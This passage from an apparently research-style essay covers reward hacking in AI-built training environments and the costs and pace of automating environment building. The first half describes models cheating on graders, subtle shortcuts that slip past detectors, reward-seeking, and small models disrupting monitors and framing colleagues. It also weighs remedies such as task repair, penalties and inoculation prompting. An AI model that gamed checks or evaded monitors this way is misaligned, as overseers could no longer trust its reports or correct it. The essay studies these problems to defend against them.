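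These are predictions. To settle them, a lab could train copies of one model with the same amount of compute on 100, 10,000 and 1 million machine-built environments, vary the share of faulty ones, and apply Højmark and colleagues' measure to each copy. Nobody has published such a test. Nor has anyone measured reward-seeking in a system like SPADE, where the model that writes the graders shares its weights with the solver and so could easily learn how the graders tend to fail.

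### Cheating in commercial models

Commercial models cheat outside these experiments too. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated in the same agent framework. The rate alone doesn't show the cause, since a model might cheat often because its training environments were faulty, its later safety training was weak, or it reads instructions loosely.

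Agents that reward-hack often explain why in their reasoning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), an overview from a research institute that warns about advanced AI, cites a study by Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Monitors can use such reasoning when it is present, though the follow-up on open models suggests that it may not always be.

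### Repairing or removing faulty tasks

The most direct remedy is to remove opportunities to cheat. When Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the cheats disabled as a control, it generally produced less misalignment. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why models keep cheating, quotes Anthropic researcher Sara Price describing strengthening environments as the company's main defence against reward hacks.

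The essay also shows how hard it is to check tasks thoroughly. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, yet Epoch AI later found errors in about a third of the official solutions. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified and found that 18.8% of the audited tasks tested for things the description didn't mention. A solver trained on such tasks could pass many of them only by guessing or getting around the grader.

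Removing the cheating rollouts and keeping the rest takes less work, but it may not be enough. The essay describes the experiment *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, in which researchers collected solutions from a model whose prompt allowed it to write special cases for incorrect tests. They removed every solution that did so, checked much of the remainder by hand, and trained a model on it without the permissive prompt. That model still cheated far more often than it had before training, presumably because the reasoning in the honest solutions still leaned towards cheating. Labs that turn successful rollouts into training data, as the SWE-Universe and ProgramGym teams did, would face the same problem if their solvers had considered a shortcut before solving the task properly.

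Task difficulty may itself add to the problem, according to one essay. Anthropic researchers have found an internal pattern resembling desperation that becomes active when a model repeatedly fails a test and makes cheating more likely. Builders aim for tasks that a solver usually fails, so this pattern may often be active even in rollouts that succeed honestly, and training would then reinforce it. This reasoning is speculative, and nobody has tested the last step.

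### Penalising shortcuts

A lab can also run a detector on each rollout and subtract reward when it finds a shortcut. What the model learns then depends on which shortcuts the detector misses. Suppose a solver can fix a bug without a shortcut 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.2. It also has two shortcuts that always pass the tests, and a shortcut scores 1 if undetected and −1 if detected.

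| Behaviour | Caught by the detector | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | never | 0.20 |
| Obvious shortcut | 95% of the time | −0.90 |
| Subtle shortcut | 10% of the time | 0.80 |

Training would eliminate the obvious shortcut and make the subtle one more common than honest work. The lab would detect fewer shortcuts and might conclude that the problem was going away.

A perfect detector would prevent this, but Højmark and colleagues argue that even then, the penalty may teach a reward-seeker only that graders now punish this particular behaviour. Its scores would improve, but it would remain just as ready to cheat where it expects no penalty. As preliminary support, they cite earlier work by Schoen and colleagues, in which training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Penalties probably still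 remove many narrow tricks, which require no beliefs about graders.

### Changing what the instructions allow

In inoculation prompting, a lab tells the model during training that taking a shortcut is acceptable, instead of preventing it. A model that cheats against instructions may learn that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. If it has permission, it should learn only to do as it was told. The permission is absent in normal use, so the cheating should mostly disappear.

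MacDiarmid and colleagues reported clear benefits from prompts that permit cheating, but Golechha and colleagues did not find them in a follow-up with an open model. They trained the small Olmo model with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a ban on cheating to a request for it. The model learned to cheat under all six, and fastest when the prompt asked it to. The highest rates of disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague came from runs with permissive prompts, although the remedy is meant to reduce such behaviour. This is weak evidence against the method, because they ran each version only once and used the drift penalty, which tended to reduce misalignment anyway. Højmark and colleagues call the method a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

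The method is attractive for machine-built environments because a lab could add the same sentence to every task without knowing which ones are faulty. However, it also makes the solver learn shortcuts faster and spend less of its training on the actual work.

A related approach is to train models on examples of good behaviour rather than excuse bad behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, a set that includes tests of reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking. These results are encouraging, but a model that had learned to recognise what alignment graders reward would improve on the same benchmarks.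 Applying the invented-document method before and after this training would help distinguish that explanation from a real improvement in the model's traits.

### The case that these are ordinary faults

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* also makes the most direct argument that explaining this behaviour doesn't require a new science. It argues that models misbehave mainly because of identifiable faults in their environments, much as 2023 models made foolish mistakes mainly because of poor data. It predicts that four to ten people, given a fair sample of 10% to 20% of a lab's environments, could probably explain the behaviour within a month or two by reading reward code and rollouts.

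Even environments with strong tests may teach a model to keep working when it should report that it is stuck. If an environment has no simulated user to report to, the solver never gets a reward for admitting it is stuck, but it occasionally gets one by carrying on. A lab can add environments that reward reporting a missing file, but a solver can discover a missing file in seconds. If no environment rewards it for concluding after hours of work that a task is impossible, it may learn to report problems only early in a task. Vendors also make different assumptions about users, which leaves persistence as the only policy that works for all of them. This explanation is a guess without direct evidence, but it suggests that when builders make deliberately impossible tasks, some should take hours to recognise as impossible.

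Much of the evidence fits the engineering view. EleutherAI had trouble getting Qwen to cheat at all, the effects in open models were uneven, the attempt to find reward-seeking in Olmo failed, and Claude's bad habits did not spread beyond graded work. Anthropic's main defence, as Price describes it, is to strengthen environments, which is also ordinary engineering work.

The o3 results are harder to attribute to flawed environments. A model can learn to seek reward even when the grader is sound, because working out what the grader rewards still earns full marks. Better checking would make a reward-seeking model behave well during training, but it would also remove the cheating that might have revealed the reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues haven't shown how much of the rise in reward-seeking in o3 came from faulty tasks. If most of it did, the same training on repaired environments should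 leave a model's honesty much less dependent on what it thinks the grader rewards.

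## Cost, autonomy and the effect on the pace of AI progress

The faults in training environments would matter less if labs could pay experts to check every task. Whether they can afford to depends on how many tasks a training run needs and how much each costs to build. The same figures help show whether agents that build environments could speed up AI progress as a whole.

### How many tasks a lab might need

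Barnett and colleagues reached their June 2025 estimate of about 10,000 years of tasks by scaling up from DeepSeek-R1. That model's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations on six years' worth of maths problems. A run a thousand times larger, at 6 × 10²⁶ operations, would be comparable to what labs then used for learning from text. It would need about 6,000 years of tasks, the same order of magnitude as their estimate. Ten thousand years is roughly the labour that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V.

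The calculation assumes that labs use the same number of rollouts per problem and passes over the data as DeepSeek. A lab that ran four times as many rollouts on each task would need only 1,500 years of tasks. The answer would also change if an hour of software work took more computing than an hour of maths. Barnett and colleagues, whose company sells environments, say there is little data on this.

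### What a billion dollars buys

In Redwood Research's September 2025 post, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion that year. He thought a company might reasonably put 5% of its spending into environments, which could easily come to $1 billion. The first two columns below are his. The third shows how long the average task would have to be for the purchased environments to supply 6,000 years of work, if each held one task. The last applies his guess that the computing to train on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000.

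| Price per environment | Number for $1 billion | Task length needed | Computing to train on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | 5 hours | $100 million to $10 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | 53 hours | $10 million to $1 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 530 hours | $1 million to $100 million |

The lowest price pays for about one hour of a decent software engineer's time, which is not much for writing and testing a five-hour task from scratch. At the highest price, each task would have to take a person about 13 working weeks, and the cost of computing would probably exceed Greenblatt's range. He expects engineers to get around this by producing many similar environments at once.

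An environment carefully built by people seems to cost close to $10,000. Reed describes Mechanize's method as one engineer spending a week on a single failure observed in a leading model. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* ran a Mechanize advertisement offering engineers a base salary of $300,000 to $400,000, or about $6,000 to $8,000 a week before bonuses. Supplying 6,000 years of eight-hour tasks this way, with one task per environment, would take over six million engineer-weeks and cost around $40 billion to $50 billion.

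AI builders are far cheaper, judging by the projects from earlier sections that published their costs.

| Project | What it built | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | A planted bug in a Python repository | 3 cents, plus a little human time |
| Zhang's experiment | An attempt to install an old version of a repository | 40 cents |
| Agent World Model | A simulated application with ten tasks | 57 cents |
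| Karten and colleagues | A fast copy of a game or physics simulator | 5 cents to about $6 |
| EnvAgent with Claude Opus 4 | An installed repository | $10.50 |
| ProgramGym | A program to replicate, with about 400 tests | 83 million tokens |

ProgramGym's tokens would cost about $1,250 at $15 per million, the price Mechanize used in its example. The real cost was probably much lower, because an agent spends many of its tokens rereading earlier text, which providers charge less for. Even so, an environment with a thorough grader can cost far more than one that merely runs.

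The price of building a task also leaves out the computing that a lab wastes on bad tasks. If a task costs B to build and C to train on, and a share v of tasks are valid, each valid task costs (B + C) / v. Suppose people build tasks for $1,000 each and 90% are valid, while an AI builds them for $1 each and 50% are valid. With $100 of computing per task, a valid task costs about $1,220 from people and $200 from the AI. With $2,400 of computing per task, the figure in Mechanize's example, a valid task costs about $3,780 from people and $4,800 from the AI. The two sources cost the same when computing is about $1,250 per task, just above the top of Greenblatt's range.

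Part of the disagreement over cheap tasks is about the price of a rollout, which Greenblatt put at $0.10 to $1 and Mechanize at $7.50. The formula counts only the money wasted on a bad task, but a task that teaches the solver to cheat does more harm than wasting money.

### The case that automation is already part of the trend

Greenblatt thought that replacing labs' poor environments with good ones was unlikely to cause the jump in AI progress that some people expected in 2025. Labs had already been improving their environments, and those improvements had contributed to the progress of late 2024 and 2025. In his view, the overall trend is fairly smooth because it combines many advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. A lab that puts more effort into environments also takes that effort from other work that was probably almost as useful.

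By the same reasoning, he expected AI's contribution to building environments to grow gradually, because an AI can help people build mediocre environments before it can build good ones mostly on its own. He saw no reason to expect a threshold at which progress suddenly takes off. He accepted that models generating their own training environments could eventually accelerate progress, and that a large breakthrough was possible. By his count, AI had seen perhaps two advances in 20 years that clearly broke the trend.

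The argument is hard to test because almost any improvement can be called part of the trend afterwards. But Greenblatt also made a more specific forecast. He guessed that engineers need a few days to make a high-quality new class of environment. To do this work, an AI would need at least 80% reliability on tasks that take a person 24 hours. He expected AI to reach that level in about three years, around September 2028. He marked the few-days figure with question marks, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

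### How close models are to 24-hour tasks

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long skilled people take on software tasks, mostly by timing them, and fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's success from that time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length here means the time people need, and models usually finish the tasks several times faster.

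Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives a 50% horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If success rates follow a logistic curve, these figures mean that the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, from 4 to 1 at 4 hours to 2 to 1 at 8 hours and even at 16. At 24 hours, the odds would be 2 to 3, a 40% chance of success. An 80% chance at 24 hours would require a 50% horizon of about 96 hours.

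Models may reach that well before 2028. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task leading models could complete had been doubling every four months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would rise from 4 hours to the 24-hour threshold in about ten months. That would be in early 2027, roughly a year and a half before Greenblatt's guess.

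Forecasters have also tended to guess too low. In January 2026, the METR forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks of that forecast. Clark later reported in *Automating AI Research* that Cotra thought 100 hours by the end of the year was not unreasonable.

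The measurements are weakest for tasks that take many hours. METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, 31 were at least eight hours long, and METR had measured how long humans take for only five of those (METR, 2026).

A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a forecast for 24-hour tasks should give little weight to how quickly models progressed from 2-minute to 30-minute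 tasks.

### Agents do much worse on a lab's own work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, whereas building an environment for a lab involves existing code, unwritten standards and goals that nobody has fully specified. Naam used data from inside AI companies to estimate 80% horizons on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

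Going from 16 minutes to 24 hours takes six and a half doublings. If each takes four months, Greenblatt's threshold would be reached at the end of 2028, close to his original date. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. At that slower rate, the threshold would be reached even later.

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Their completion rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. From August to October, their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 43% for building research infrastructure, the category that seems closest to building reinforcement-learning environments. OpenAI also warned that work that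 looks finished can need a lot of human correction.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes a task even closer to building training environments, in which models design new AI evaluations. An evaluation has much the same parts as a training environment, including tasks and a way of scoring them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If those judgments are right, models had only just become good enough at designing evaluations by late 2026, even though they could already complete much longer programming tasks.

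### Which parts of the work are easy to check

Greenblatt offered an explanation for this unevenness in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026. He tentatively put the 50% horizon of public models at between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. This was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be four times. On each of two large software projects, his agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work after he had spent an hour or two writing instructions.

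Agents can do this because they can write a test suite and then work against it for a long time. A bad decision shows up as a failed test, and the agent fixes it. Without such tests, agents depend on their own judgment, which Greenblatt found poor and slower to improve than their other skills. They often thought something was good when it wasn't, or stopped before trying anything difficult.

He listed building reinforcement-learning environments among the tasks that might or might not belong in the easy category. He wrote that it is hard to verify that an environment is reasonable, and unclear how much harm results if a fairly large share of them are badly flawed.

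The projects in earlier sections suggest dividing the work by how easily each part can be checked. Installing an old repository is easy to check when the programmer's own fix and tests are available, so a builder can keep trying until the tests behave correctly. The same goes for copying a simulator that already runs. Writing a grader without a correct solution is much harder to check, and agents often got it wrong in VerifierBench. The builder can't measure whether a task is worth learning from until a solver has trained on it, which takes computing power. A single time horizon for "building environments" therefore leaves out large differences between these parts, and labs can hand some of them to agents years before others.

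### An agent that built an environment and trained on it

NVIDIA published a small demonstration of the whole process in 2026. Codex, running GPT-5.5, first set up NVIDIA's training software on a rented machine with one graphics processor, which took 40 minutes to an hour. It then wrote an environment called "star count", which draws coloured stars on canvases of different sizes for a model to count by colour. Finally, it trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen vision model on this task, raising its accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%.

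People made most of the choices that need judgment. They picked the skill, named an existing environment for Codex to use as a template, and chose the model to train. They also set a five-hour limit and told Codex to measure the untrained model first. Codex worked from written instructions on running experiments, keeping records and managing the machine. The campaign prompt specified supervised training, so the published gain is not evidence that the environment works for reinforcement learning.

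The grader was also about as easy to build as possible, because the program that draws the stars already has the correct count. The demonstration shows that an agent can do the engineering from an empty machine to a trained model when a person has specified a simple skill. It gives little evidence of whether an agent could decide that a model needs to practise counting, or build an environment for a skill whose tasks have no known answers.

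Clark cites a broader test called PostTrainBench, in which agents receive a small open model and must find their own way to improve its score on a benchmark by further training. In April 2026, the best agents reached 25% to 28%, roughly half the improvement achieved by the models' own developers, whose versions reached 51%.

### Whether better models will speed up the next ones

The optimistic view is that a better model builds better environments, which train a still better model. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to develop its own successor without people by the end of 2028. He argues that most AI research is methodical engineering that doesn't need radical new ideas, so agents could automate much of it before they become very creative.

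The gains from a loop like this can still shrink with each round. Suppose a new model scores 10 points higher on some test, the better environments it builds add 3 points to the next model, and that model's environments add 0.9 to the one after. If the pattern continues, the total gain levels off at about 14 points. It keeps growing only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. SPADE's gains show that a model can improve by training on its own environments, but its builder and solver changed together, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a given improvement in the builder adds. A lab could measure this by having successive models build environments for identical copies of one solver, using the same amount of compute each time.

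The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research in general is stronger. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on November 5, 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but considered that share very uncertain. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

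This was faster than Greenblatt had expected. He had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So the trend did bend upwards, at least at one company and on easily checked tasks.

The cause of the change is less clear. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle this because the public version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most useful, which Anthropic removed.

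The figure also doesn't show how much came from environments. If building them took a third of a lab's research time, and AI reduced that time to zero, the lab would move 1.5 times as fast. Saving that time would double the pace only if building environments had taken half of the lab's research time. Better environments could also make each training run more productive, which this calculation leaves out.

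### Computing and judgment as limits

Training on environments can be expensive even when building them is cheap. At Greenblatt's prices, one pass over ten million tasks could cost up to $10 billion in computing, even if an AI built them for free. As building gets cheaper, computing makes up a larger share of the total cost, and a lab gains more from choosing good tasks than from making additional ones.

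METR's experiment with what it calls the expenditure horizon gives some idea of how well agents use expensive resources. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per run. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents gave better value than people only for budgets below a threshold that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made none. Easy gains were scarce because the agents started from the 78th record in a public contest to speed up this training run. The result still suggests that agents' advantage shrinks as experiments get more expensive, which would apply to testing a new collection of environments.

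On the other side, METR's investigation of Anthropic found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the work. The finding also concerns progress on tasks that are easy to check, so it has little bearing on the dispute over whether a builder needs to understand a field such as medicine before it can set useful tasks there.

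### Whether the gains reach other kinds of work

Reed accepts that AI research may become fully automated but doubts that this would quickly produce a model that is superhuman at everything. He sees the week of work that Mechanize spends per failure as a sign that skills learned in one environment don't carry over far. He argues that if they did, AI companies would have shown it by now, after more than a year of heavy investment. Barnett and colleagues agree that models trained on a few environments generalise poorly but expect training on thousands of varied ones to fix this, much as GPT-3 gained broad abilities from a larger and more varied body of text.

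One reply to Reed is that AI researchers could invent a method that lets a model learn a new job quickly once it starts. He answers that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to compare such methods, and that companies can get those problems only by putting models to work across the economy.

Several findings fit his view. Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. In METR's November update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and designing evaluations. Greenblatt also doubts that good judgment currently transfers well between fields, and thinks it comes mostly from pretraining or reinforcement learning in the field itself.

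But agents have improved at messy work too. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on four-to-eight-hour research tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and they completed 58% of analytical tasks and 69% of communication tasks, which are harder to score than code. These results are hard to explain if skills don't carry over beyond the environments where agents learned them. However, an AI lab knows its own work unusually well and can build environments from it, so this isn't a clean test. Similar records from a hospital or a factory, where the lab has no such advantage, would be better evidence of how far skills carry over.
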